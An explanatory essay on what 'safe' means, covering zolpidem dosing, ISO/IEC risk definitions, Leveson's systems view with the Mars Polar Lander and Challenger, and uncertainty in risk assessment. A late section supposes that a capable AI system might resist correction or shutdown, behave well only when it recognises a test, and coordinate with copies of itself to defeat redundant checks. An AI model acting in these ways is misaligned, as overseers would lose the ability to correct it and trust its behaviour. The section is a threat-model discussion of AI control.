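# What counts as safety, and who decides: technical reliability and the social, ethical and political sides of harm

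## What people mean when they call something safe

In everyday use, safety means protection from harm. People expect it of medicines, cars, bridges, workplaces and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). Specialists who work on safety disagree about what it means. Many engineers call a product safe if it does what its designers specified and seldom fails. The term is broader for many social scientists and campaigners, who also consider who gets hurt, who bears the burden of preventing harm, and who set the standard.

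The sleeping pill zolpidem, best known under the brand name Ambien, illustrates the gap. About nine million Americans received it from pharmacies in 2011, 63% of them women. The label recommended the same bedtime dose for men and women, 10 milligrams of the standard tablet. In January 2013, when the drug had been on the US market for nearly twenty years, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, told the manufacturers to halve the dose for women.

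*Risk of next-morning impairment after use of insomnia drugs* (FDA, 2013) reports evidence that zolpidem can impair driving the morning after it is taken. Driving simulations and laboratory studies indicated that blood levels above about 50 nanograms per millilitre can impair driving enough to make a crash more likely. Separate trials, with roughly 250 men and 250 women, measured blood levels eight hours after a 10-milligram dose. About 15% of the women were still above that level, compared with 3% of the men, because women's bodies clear zolpidem more slowly. Pooling the two groups gives a figure of about 9%, which understates the risk for women and overstates it for men. Patients could not count on noticing the impairment, since it can persist in someone who feels fully awake. On the FDA's reading, a drug that had passed its tests was unsafe, at the recommended dose, for a sizeable minority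 of the people taking it.

### Six terms

Most arguments about safety use the following vocabulary. The examples all come from the life of the same pill.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A non-trivial setback to someone's life, health, interests or standing | A driver breaks her leg in a crash |
| Hazard | A state of a system that can lead to harm but has not yet done so | She sets off for work with too much of the drug in her blood |
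| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | The chance that she crashes, taken together with how bad the injuries would be |
| Reliability | The probability that a component or system does what its specification says, for a given time under given conditions | Almost every tablet in a batch contains 10 milligrams and dissolves on schedule |
| Security | Protection against deliberate attack | A sealed cap makes it hard for anyone to poison the bottle |
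| Sociotechnical system | A technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives through which it acts | The pill, its label, the doctor, the regulator, and an employer who wants staff at their desks by eight |

Not everyone would accept these definitions, and harm is the most contentious. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC issue to people who draft technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. If a bank's software turns down creditworthy applicants because of their race, it is hard to find any harm under that definition, because nobody is physically injured and nothing is damaged. The wider definition in the table counts the refusal as a setback to the applicants' interests and standing. Much of the disagreement is about which setbacks should count as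 harm.

"Risk" causes a different problem, because in everyday English it can mean a bad event, the cause of the event ("smoking is a risk"), or just its probability ("the risk of rain is 50%"). Risk analysts usually mean probability and severity together, and most commonly multiply the two. By this method, a 1-in-1,000 chance of an injury that causes ten days of lost work equals a 1-in-10,000 chance of one that causes a hundred, because each works out to a hundredth of a day. Using the method means assuming that the two are equally bad.

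Reliability is easy to mistake for safety, and the pill is a good corrective. The trouble lay in the recommended dose, and a perfectly made tablet would have delivered that dose perfectly. Engineers have a pair of terms for this. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, gloss verification as asking "did I build the system right?" and validation as asking "did I build the right system?" A tablet with exactly 10 milligrams in it passes the first check. One dose for everybody is a candidate for failing the second. (Serious accidents can also happen in complex systems in which every single part works as specified.)

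Authors distinguish safety from security in different ways. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) adopt an earlier distinction in which security is protection from deliberate threats and safety is protection from any situation likely to cause harm, including a toxic workplace. Under this definition, locking out known attackers may do little for the safety of someone who is being harmed in other ways. Writers on AI draw the line in at least two places. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses safety to refer to unintended harm in settings where nobody is attacking the system. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and reserve security for resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks. If a fraudster gets a properly working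 chatbot to write scam letters, that is a safety problem under Bengio and colleagues' definition, but arguably not under the narrower one.

### No risk, tolerable risk and acceptable risk

"Safe" in the absolute sense means that there is no risk of the harm in question. Some writers on aviation have used it this way, equating safety with the absence of accidents. "Safe" in the relative sense means that someone has reduced the risk to a tolerable level. Regulators and engineers nearly always use the relative sense because hardly anything is free of risk. Even a person who stays at home to avoid traffic may fall down the stairs. The US Supreme Court has also stated that safe does not mean risk-free.

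ISO and IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so something can be safe and still carry some risk. They warn that the public tends to take "safe" to mean free from all risk, and they advise drafters to avoid using "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where possible. For example, they recommend "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", and "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering".

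The zolpidem decision was also relative. For the slow-release version of the drug, the FDA cut the recommended dose for women from 12.5 to 6.25 milligrams. About 33% of women had been above the driving threshold eight hours after the old dose, and about 15% still were after the new one. That is roughly the share the FDA reported for the standard 10-milligram tablet, a dose it was also halving. To address part of the remaining risk, the agency warned that the slow-release version may be the wrong choice for patients who have to drive the next morning.

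The ISO/IEC guide defines tolerable risk as the level that is "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", and lists fitness for purpose and cost effectiveness among the other relevant factors. Under the guide, drafters should also review this level when new technology or knowledge makes a further improvement affordable. A product can therefore stop being safe without changing, because society's values, technology or knowledge have changed. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry on energy-storage systems in the IEC's online vocabulary, also sets no fixed threshold and includes a note that intolerable risk needs to be defined case by case.

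Acceptable risk is a further idea, though ISO and IEC treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. There is good reason to keep acceptability separate from safety. Whether to accept a risk depends on what the benefit is, who receives it, whether the person at risk agreed, and what the alternatives are, none of which changes the size of the risk. Most people would say a firefighter who enters a burning house to save a child takes a risk worth taking, but nobody would call the house safe for that reason. A factory that imposes a very small extra risk on its neighbours, without asking them and only for its owners' profit, may be doing something unacceptable even if the risk is low by ordinary measures. If the two ideas are merged, any sufficiently good reason for running a risk makes the thing "safe", and the person who bears the risk loses the plainest word for objecting to it.

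### Four questions inside one

Deciding whether something is safe means answering at least four questions: what it is safe from, who it is safe for, who judges it safe, and who is accountable if it turns out not to be.

A drug can pose little risk of one harm and a high risk of another. Before 2013, zolpidem's label already listed drowsiness as a side effect, and since 2007 it had included fuller information about patients who get out of bed and drive while not fully awake. The 2013 change mainly concerned reduced alertness in people who are up, dressed and feeling fine. Tests mostly detect the harms that their designers thought to look for.

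*For whom* a product is safe depends on more than sex. Most women on the old dose stayed below the threshold, and doctors already had instructions to give elderly patients less. The drug also endangered other people on the road, who had not taken it and got no benefit from it. ISO and IEC ask drafters to consider "vulnerable consumers", who are at greater risk because of their age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information. Drafters must also allow for predictable misuse. If a product is safe only when used by an attentive, healthy adult who reads the leaflet, buyers may overestimate how many people it is safe for.

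Whether something counts as safe also depends on who judges it. The FDA reasoned from blood levels of zolpidem to driving ability, and on that basis recommended a lower dose for women. According to *Gender differences in spontaneous adverse event reports associated with zolpidem*, a study of side-effect reports in South Korea, some researchers argue that the lower dose lacks confirming clinical evidence. One analysis of data from an existing study found that women cleared the drug more slowly, but found no difference between the sexes in how well it worked or in adverse reactions. South Korea had not lowered the starting dose for women. The two sides agree about the slower clearance but disagree about how much a blood measurement should count when men and women have similar recorded reactions, and how much proof a regulator needs before it acts. Some philosophers place such judgements between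 plain fact and private opinion, because they rest on shared standards and evidence. De and colleagues instead emphasise the power of whoever gets to define safety.

The last question is who is responsible when a product causes harm. By 2013 the FDA had received about 700 reports linking zolpidem with impaired driving or road accidents. FDA's *Questions and Answers* on the decision explains that the agency had not relied on these reports because they often left out the dose, when it was taken, when the accident happened, and whether the driver had taken alcohol or other drugs. In most cases it was therefore hard to tell whether zolpidem was to blame. Eventually, manufacturers had to rewrite labels, doctors were to prescribe the lowest dose that worked, and patients were to ask about driving. These measures do not settle what anyone owes a person who followed the old label and crashed.

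People who take a technical view would call something safe when competent testers find that its risk of causing specified harms to users, under stated conditions, is below a set limit. If the risk exceeds that limit, the designer, manufacturer or operator is responsible.

People who take a social and political view count discrimination and exclusion as harms, look first at the people with the least power to protect themselves, and want those people to have a say in setting the limit. They would hold whoever set the standard accountable, along with whoever built the product.

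Few people hold either view in a pure form. The ISO/IEC guide is highly technical, yet it bases its central definition on the values of society. De and colleagues tie safety to inclusion, equitable access, transparency and accountability, but they also list technical reliability as part of it.

The disagreement became especially prominent in AI, partly because two research communities developed side by side with different ideas of safety. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces both to older work on safety engineering and the ethics of technology, and dates their formation as fields to the mid-2010s. One community, influenced by philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, set out to keep very capable future systems under human control. The other studied unfair and unaccountable decisions by systems already in use. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg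 and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. The first became known as "AI safety" and the second as "AI ethics". Silva and Oduro (2026) object in *Whose Safety?* that, as a result, discrimination now mostly counts as an ethics topic and catastrophe as a safety one. General usage follows this division much less neatly. Casper and Mindermann's safety agenda covers dependable software agents for business, child protection, users' mental health, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found no consensus on what makes a piece of research "AI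 safety".

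## Why reliable systems can be unsafe

Engineers who treat safety as a matter of reliability write down what each part of a system must do and under what conditions, test each part against that specification, and add backups wherever a single failure could hurt someone. Then they measure how often things fail and work on the most frequent failures. This is a good method. It produces numbers that an outsider can check, and it shows managers where to spend money next.

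Adding backups can greatly reduce the calculated chance of failure. Suppose a pressurised tank has two relief valves, and each fails to open once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the valves fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. A third valve of the same quality would reduce the chance that all of them fail to one in a billion.

The one-in-a-million figure assumes that the valves fail independently. Suppose that a shared cause, such as a badly trained maintenance crew, also disables both valves once in 10,000 demands. The chance of a double failure is then 1/10,000 plus roughly 1/1,000,000, or about 101 in a million, which is about 100 times higher. Better valves would hardly help. If each were ten times more reliable, the independent part would shrink to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about 100 in a million. A third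 valve maintained by the same crew would not help much either. Testing the valves one at a time would give little warning of the problem, because the shared cause accounts for only about one in eleven of each valve's failures.

Nancy Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that most serious accidents involve failures with common causes. When the pesticide plant at Bhopal in India leaked toxic gas in 1984, the refrigeration unit, the water spouts, the flare tower and the vent scrubber were all out of action, as were several of the instruments that monitored the plant. Leveson attributes this to engineering and management decisions with common origins. An analyst who multiplied the separate failure rates would have called it a once-in-a-lifetime coincidence. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a simpler case,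 in which an airliner out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the rubber seals off all three new oil plugs.

Reliability engineers know about shared causes and try to include them in their calculations, but a design flaw that nobody has noticed is harder to include. Leveson describes a US Air Force system that, like the tank above, had a main relief valve and a backup. An operator sent the command to open the main valve, and the indicator lights came on, but the valve had not moved. The lights showed only that power had reached it. The operator therefore saw no reason to use the backup, and the system exploded. Analysts had correctly calculated that the two valves were unlikely to fail together, but the explosion happened without the backup failing, because nobody tried to open it.

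Leveson concludes that safety and reliability are different properties. An engineer can test on a bench how often a valve opens on command, but not whether it is safe, because that depends on what the valve is connected to and who is nearby. Leveson calls safety *emergent* because it exists only at the level of the whole system and arises from the way the parts interact with one another and their surroundings. A gun fired in an empty desert may be both reliable and safe, but firing it in a crowded shopping mall is dangerous even though the gun is just as reliable.

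### A crash in which nothing broke

Leveson's standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, worked out the probable sequence of events in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000).

1. At about 1,500 metres, still on its parachute, the lander unfolded its three legs. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the jolt of unfolding typically set off a false signal. In tests these lasted between about 5 and 33 thousandths of a second.
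2. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and counted two "contact" readings in a row as a touchdown. A false signal of 20 thousandths of a second was always long enough. The software stored the result.
3. The false signal died away, but no line of code cleared the stored result.
4. About a minute later the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres, the cue for the software to start acting on touchdown data. A built-in check looked for sensors stuck on "contact". It found none, since the signal had long since stopped.
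5. The stored touchdown was still there. The software shut down the engines, and the lander fell to the surface, hitting it at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour).

Each piece of this design made sense by itself. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of landing, or the craft might tip over. The software began reading the sensors early because sudden changes in processor load had caused trouble on other missions. The false signals were a known quirk of the sensors. Leveson calls the result a component interaction accident, as opposed to one that starts when a component fails.

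The craft sent no data during its descent, so the board could not confirm the sequence, though it had "little doubt" about the cause. In two later tests on a similar lander under Mars-like conditions, unfolding the legs both times produced signals that would have shut down the engines. Adding one line of code fixed the problem.

The JPL board's findings complicate the account in Leveson's book. The requirements for the whole spacecraft included a rule against using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, but engineers left this rule out when they wrote the separate software specification. The programmers therefore met a faulty specification. The board thought that an ordinary software test would have caught the fault if the specification had required protection against false signals.

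Engineers had other chances to catch the problem. A leg test in June 1997 revealed the signals, but the engineers who reviewed the software two weeks later did not take them into account, and the sensor specialist was not at the review. A test of the assembled craft a year later might have exposed the problem, but the sensors had been wired incorrectly. Technicians corrected the wiring but never repeated the leg deployment.

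Testing the sensors and the software separately, against the documents their makers were using, would not have revealed the danger, because one team knew about the signals and another knew how the software would treat them. A defender of the technical view could fairly say that the method failed at its first step, writing the specification, and that more careful engineering would have saved the lander. But JPL had asked for a Mars landing at about half the price of the previous one, with few of its own staff supervising the contractor. It is hard to say whether a lack of money caused this error. The Los Angeles Times article *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reported an outside estimate that the failed missions were about 30% underfunded.

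### Safe systems that often fail

A system can also be safe without being very reliable. For example, a railway signal can be designed to turn red whenever its circuit breaks, which engineers call a fail-safe design. If the circuit breaks often, the line will be unreliable and passengers will be late, but the broken signal will not send their train into the back of another.

Leveson's human example is an operator who departs from procedure. Such an operator is by definition unreliable, yet operators have prevented accidents this way when the procedure turned out to be dangerous. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, one of the operators' major mistakes was to follow the procedures they had.

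Sometimes a designer has to trade reliability against safety. A stronger tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse. The best protections against accidentally detonating a nuclear weapon also make it less likely to go off when its owners want it to.

Leveson says that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported, but the claim that it is not necessary needs more care. The railway signal is safe only because it dependably turns red when the circuit breaks, so its safety still depends on a certain kind of reliability. Stopping also has to be safe. A train can stop, but unreliability is itself dangerous in an aircraft over the Atlantic, which cannot stop, or in a pacemaker, which does not help the patient by going dormant.

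### Normal accidents and normal deviance

Some sociologists doubt that better engineering can solve the problem. After Three Mile Island, Charles Perrow argued that systems with two features will have accidents however careful their designers and operators are. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that the parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot follow at the time. The second is tight coupling, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others because there is little slack. An entry on the theory, titled *Normal Accidents*, gives the university as an example of a complex system with loose coupling. If a teacher is absent or a decision turns out badly, there is usually time to find a substitute or change the decision. A dam is tightly coupled, so one failing component causes others to fail.

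In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow called accidents in systems with both features "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they happen often. He argued that the usual remedy, adding warnings and safeguards, makes a system more complex and may create new kinds of accident. In 1966, for example, part of the core of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. Perrow concluded that nobody should build systems of this type if an accident would be catastrophic.

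Dulac and colleagues accept much of Perrow's diagnosis but find his conclusion too pessimistic. They read him as considering only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, use a less dangerous material or loosen the coupling, and these changes often make a system simpler. Engineers also don't have to foresee every accident. For example, a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing all the ways it might sink.

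A rival group of researchers pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control as complex, tightly coupled operations with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues reply that these operations are loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers, for instance, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. This is plausible, but it exposes a weakness in Perrow's theory. If people can reclassify any system with a good record as loosely coupled, it is hard to see what record could count against the theory.

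Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied the Challenger disaster to understand how organisations get used to danger. The space shuttle broke apart in 1986 after a rubber O-ring seal failed in cold weather. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on her account of the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a degraded state as normal because nothing bad follows straight away. A few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures the rockets were designed for, but pressures at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch. According to Dulac and colleagues, the backup made things worse. Managers took comfort from a second O-ring, but the failure of the first led the second to fail.

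A run of successes is poor evidence of safety. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch, but even if every flight had carried a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, the chance of completing all 24 without one would have been about 38%. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components, some with backups, whose failure could destroy it. NASA also routinely made exceptions, and at any time it had over 3,000 waivers in force that allowed the shuttle to fly with unresolved problems.

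### Applying the lessons to AI

Kroll and colleagues think AI developers are repeating these mistakes. They reviewed published research on selected disasters, from Chernobyl to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, and sorted the organisational causes into six "unlearned lessons". Organisations misjudge risk, reward the wrong behaviour, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news, assume safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators and users.

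The Challenger disaster is their leading case of misjudged risk. People in various teams knew about the danger, but the organisation failed to combine what they knew. They also cite the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators were so confident in its design that they ignored or discounted incidents.

The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the role of incentives, as well as Leveson's point about context. Under business pressure, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the new airliner. The airliner's version differed in important ways, so the tanker record, even if entirely accurate, described a different system. Pilots did not know about the differences. Fatal crashes followed, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

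According to Kroll and colleagues, most AI safety work makes a similar leap. Benchmarks score a model on a fixed set of tasks, alignment training adjusts it to behave as its developers want, and red-teamers try to provoke bad behaviour. Kroll and colleagues treat all three as work on a component, since the model is only one part of the hospital, bank or office that uses it. They argue that good results are necessary but do not establish safety on their own.

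In one example, a medical chatbot recommends a drug the patient should not take, and the blame falls on the nurse whose job is to check its advice. A benchmark can measure how often the chatbot makes this mistake, but not whether the nurse has the time, information and standing to overrule it. Careful developers can overlook such things too. The developers of one health-care algorithm were explicitly worried about bias, but they still used cost as a proxy for need. Tests also achieve little if a company's leaders release products that fail them.

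Kroll and colleagues describe an encouraging precedent from the software industry. Engineers who keep large websites running agree with management on an "error budget", which is a limit on acceptable failure. If a service exceeds it, they delay new features. The calculation is easy, but it matters more that management has committed to the limit in advance and that the limit is deliberately hard to override. Kroll and colleagues add that error budgets protect uptime, which companies already want, and that outside pressure such as regulation may be necessary where safety conflicts with profit.

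The six lessons are believable, but the method cannot show how much each one matters, because every case in the collection ended badly. Kroll and colleagues say that the preconditions of disaster are widespread in the technology sector, which implies that many organisations have them and never suffer a disaster. To find out how much a rushed culture raises the risk, researchers would have to compare rushed and unrushed organisations, including those where nothing went wrong.

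The claim about testing is also stronger for some practices than for others. A multiple-choice benchmark does examine a model in isolation, but a red team can test a good part of the system by attacking a finished product along with its filters, connections to other software and supervising staff. How much the red team reveals depends on what it may attack.

Kroll and colleagues also write that a system that causes harm is unsafe at any level of performance. Taken literally, this means every car on the road is unsafe. The ISO/IEC definition is much less strict, since it allows a safe product to carry a tolerable risk. Kroll and colleagues defend their stricter use by separating safety, which aims to eliminate defined losses, from risk management, which aims to keep the probability of those losses below some limit. Many engineers would regard risk management as the only kind of safety available.

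### What the systems view still needs

Reliability still matters. Kroll and colleagues, more cautious here than Leveson, call checking components a "necessary but insufficient" step. Better components can also save many lives. Between 1888 and 1894, some 16,000 American railway workers died in accidents while coupling wagons together, and managers blamed carelessness. Congress had to make automatic couplers compulsory, in 1893, to get the railways to install them. Within about three years the death rate had fallen by 35%.

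Leveson's alternative to adding up failure rates is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. For the Mars lander, an analyst might start with the loss to avoid, which is the destruction of the spacecraft. The hazard is that the engines are off while the craft is still in the air, so they must stay on until it reaches the ground. The analyst would then ask what can switch the engines off, what information that decision relies on, and how the information could be wrong. These questions lead to the leg sensors without anyone estimating a failure rate. The same questions apply to managers and regulators, who also control things and act on faulty information.

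Leveson considers older techniques inadequate if they focus on failing components, but the lander case doesn't clearly support this view. A few days before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts completed a fault-tree analysis, a traditional technique that works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. They listed a premature touchdown signal as one way the landing could fail, but stopped worrying about it after the contractor described how it had designed and tested the software. That description turned out to be wrong. The older technique had identified the relevant hazard, and experts using a newer one could have relied on the same wrong description.

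The systems approach also has to begin with a list of losses, and what goes on it depends partly on who has the power to write it. Leveson says that the definition of an accident usually comes from the customer and occasionally from a government agency. The list can include more than death and injury. *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), in NASA's ASK Magazine, includes destroyed property, failed missions and environmental damage. For one proposed mission to an icy moon, the designers listed the killing or mutation of any organisms that might live there. If a loss is not on the list, analysts will not look for the hazards that lead to it, however rigorous the rest of their work. Kroll and colleagues see a related danger in STAMP itself, which is that the more detailed the analysis, the more easily people may mistake passing it for being safe.

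### Whether powerful AI is a new kind of hazard

Kroll and colleagues deny that AI needs a new theory of safety. They say that Nick Bostrom, Dan Hendrycks and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, mistakenly assume AI is too novel for traditional concepts to work. They decline to consider risks from hypothetical future systems.

People who worry about very capable AI can agree with everything Leveson says about valves and landers and still think that accident models mostly deal with parts that break, interact badly or are poorly managed. A capable AI system, unlike a valve, might work against the people trying to control it.

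Leveson writes that a controller needs a goal, a means of affecting the process, a model of it and a way of observing its state. An AI system could threaten the last three. It might resist correction or shutdown. Its developers have only a rough model of how it works, because they trained it instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. If it can recognise a test, it might behave well during the test and differently afterwards. The lander's sensors also gave false signals, but they could not distinguish a test from a real landing.

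Redundancy also protects less when a company has one copy of a model check the work of another. Both copies come from the same training, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in the other, just as one bad crew can leave the same fault in two valves. If the copies could also coordinate, their failures would no longer be even roughly random. Finally, industries such as aviation have learned a great deal from crashes, but this doesn't help with an accident that leaves nobody able to apply the lesson.

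Defenders of the systems view have a reasonable answer to part of this. Safety researchers have spent decades studying organisations, which are full of people who hide information and resist control. Rushed schedules and suppressed warnings would also make a powerful AI system more dangerous, whatever its other faults. But Kroll and colleagues leave open whether STAMP would need changes for systems that learn their behaviour from data. Records of past disasters cannot settle the question, because they cover only the kinds of accident that have already happened. Security engineers, who assume an intelligent opponent from the start, may have more to contribute here than accident investigators.

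## Safety as a judgement made under uncertainty

A safety assessment can be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where the assessment was badly wrong, and argue that risk figures should allow for such errors. Some philosophers argue that doubt about an estimate makes a thing less safe, even if nobody could produce a better estimate. Others reply that such doubt either changes the estimate or makes no difference to how safe the thing is.

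Risk analysts multiply the probability of a harm by its severity to get the expected harm, or expected deaths when they count only deaths. Using this figure as the measure of risk became common after an influential 1975 study of reactor safety. In 2003 the physicist Bernard Cohen still called this kind of analysis the only meaningful way to judge how risky a technology is.

The main argument for the measure is that it minimises harm in the long run. If a new treatment cuts the expected number of heart-attack deaths in a country from 400,000 to 300,000 a year, about 100,000 fewer people will die each year, because chance differences between so many separate cases mostly cancel out.

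This argument is weaker for one-off decisions. Suppose medicine A has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing a million people and otherwise kills nobody, while medicine B has an even chance of killing 30 people or none. Expected deaths are 10 for A and 15 for B, but many people would call B safer because it cannot kill more than 30. A defender of expected harm can reply that a society makes thousands of different one-off decisions, and their outcomes average out too. That seems right for ordinary accidents, but it fails if one outcome is so bad that no later run of good luck could make up for it.

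Calculating expected harm also requires a common scale of severity, and it is unclear how many broken legs are as bad as one death. Analysts often count only deaths and assume that lesser harms rise and fall with them.

### The argument from uncertainty

*Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson, 2006) makes the best-known philosophical case against equating safety with low risk.

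1. A definition of safety for public decisions should fit what people want to know when they ask whether something is safe.
2. How safe something is depends partly on how severe the possible harm is and how probable it is.
3. Outside casinos and textbooks, people rarely know these probabilities. They have estimates, and some estimates rest on much better evidence than others.
4. If two options have the same estimated harm and probability, but one estimate rests on long experience and the other on guesswork, the first option is safer.
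5. Risk in the standard technical sense includes only harm and probability, so on that measure the two options are equal.

It follows that safety is more than low risk. The missing ingredient is epistemic uncertainty, meaning how unsure we are of our own estimates.

The fourth premise deserves the most scrutiny. A traveller in the jungle might come to an old wooden bridge and hear from people in the nearest village that bridges of this type collapse under fewer than one in 10,000 walkers. At another bridge, a team of scientists carefully inspects the structure and puts the chance of collapse at one in 5,000. Many people would rather cross the second bridge, although its estimated risk is at least twice as high.

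Someone who thinks probability can express every kind of doubt has a good answer. Suppose the traveller is 90% confident that the villagers' figure is about right, and fears that otherwise the true figure is one in 100. The overall chance of collapse is then 0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1/100, or about one in 900. Probability alone makes the first bridge more dangerous, so there is no need for a third ingredient.

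The weak point of this answer is that the traveller made up the 90% and the one in 100. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) borrows decision theory's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they know them only roughly or not at all. Betting at roulette is a decision under risk, while choosing between two dinner parties is a decision under uncertainty. Uncertainty also covers outcomes that nobody has thought of, for which any probability would be made up. Nobody can keep all these doubts in mind at once, and *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes how people simplify by turning them into probabilities or even firm beliefs. This simplification is useful, but people easily forget they have made it.

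Hansson's evidence comes from engineering practice. Engineers often design a bridge to carry, for example, twice the greatest load they expect. This safety factor covers unusually heavy loads and weak materials, for which they may have statistics, but also mistakes in the theory, unknown ways of failing and human error. Even where statistics exist, they may not show how often extreme cases occur. Two standard mathematical curves can fit a material's test results equally well but give very different probabilities for an exceptionally weak piece.

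Hansson also imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer would install them anyway, because the calculation might be wrong. (The *Titanic*, which people also believed to be unsinkable, carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.)

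Möller's *Safety and decision-making* (2006) concludes that common engineering principles make full sense only if safety includes reducing uncertainty as well as risk. Möller thus offers engineering practice as support for the philosophical definition of safety.

An analyst could, however, recommend lifeboats and still hold that safety is low risk, by including the chance that the risk analysis is wrong. Suppose the analysis puts the chance of sinking at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it is badly mistaken and the true figure is one in 100. The overall chance of sinking is then about one in 100,000, roughly 10,000 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Hansson doubts that anyone can accurately correct a calculation for the chance that it is wrong. Bishop and colleagues are more hopeful that basic quantitative reasoning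 can help. A rough correction seems better than none, provided nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

### Control, and whose judgement counts

Möller, Hansson and Peterson reject control as a fourth ingredient of safety, although people often feel safer when they can intervene. A nearly automatic nuclear plant may be safer than one that depends on frequent decisions by badly trained staff. Even excellent staff could make a plant less safe if they had to make adjustments that a machine makes faster. More control improves safety only when it makes an accident less likely or less severe, and the definition already includes both.

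Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, argues that the remaining three ingredients rule out a strictly objective concept of safety. An objective concept would make the safety of a bridge depend only on facts about the bridge and its surroundings, whatever anyone believed. But people who have to decide whether to cross never have those facts in full, only estimates. A purely subjective concept would be worse, since a confident fool would be safe on a rotten plank. Möller proposes an intersubjective concept, which rests on shared standards and evidence and comes as close to objectivity as our knowledge allows. (Feminist writers use "intersubjective" differently, for something that people create in their relations with one another.)

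Probabilities of harm should rest on the best judgement available from the community of experts, rather than on a lone expert's hunch or an opinion poll. It is less clear who should judge severity. Doctors can estimate how many patients aged 25 and how many aged 95 will die in an operation, but they are not trained to judge whether a death at 25 and a death at 95 are equally bad.

Oddly, the intersubjective concept of safety implies that an inspection can make a bridge safer without anyone touching it. Most people would say the inspection revealed how safe the bridge already was. Similarly, the FDA's reasoning in 2013 implies that the old dose of zolpidem had been too high for many women for twenty years, including the years when no expert thought so. Möller could fairly reply that the 2013 verdict was also an expert judgement, only a better-informed one, but people still need a way to say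 that earlier experts were wrong about what was safe. The intersubjective concept seems to fit the question "is it reasonable to rely on this?" better than "will this hurt anyone?"

### At least as safe as

Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, found that in everyday language people often use "safe" to compare things, as in "safer than". This counts against treating safety as all or nothing, and it makes "at least as safe as" a sensible relation to define. The following version is a reconstruction and does not use the philosophers' own notation. Let H(X) be the severity of the harm that option X could cause, P(X) its estimated probability, and U(X) the uncertainty of the estimates. Then X is at least as safe as Y if

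H(X) ≤ H(Y), P(X) ≤ P(Y) and U(X) ≤ U(Y).

X is safer than Y if at least one of these is also strictly smaller. The rule is hard to dispute, but it often gives no answer, because one option may be better in one respect and worse in another. Theorists also have no agreed measure of U. Some use a simple range of probabilities, while others give every possible probability its own degree of plausibility.

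In a choice between the certain death of one person and a 1% chance that 100 people die, each option has one expected death. The rule ranks neither above the other, because the first has the less severe outcome and the second has the lower probability.

If the 1% is only a best guess and the true figure could be anything from 0.1% to 10%, the gamble would carry between 0.1 and 10 expected deaths. The rule still cannot rank this gamble against the certain death, but it ranks it below a gamble with a risk known to be 1%.

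Uncertainty about the probability may also change the expected harm, depending on how likely each figure in the range is. If 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely, the average is 3.7%, so the gamble carries 3.7 expected deaths. The average is above 1% because a risk ten times higher adds nine expected deaths, while a risk ten times lower removes only 0.9. Someone who judges by expected harm and accounts for this uncertainty may well prefer the certain death of one person.

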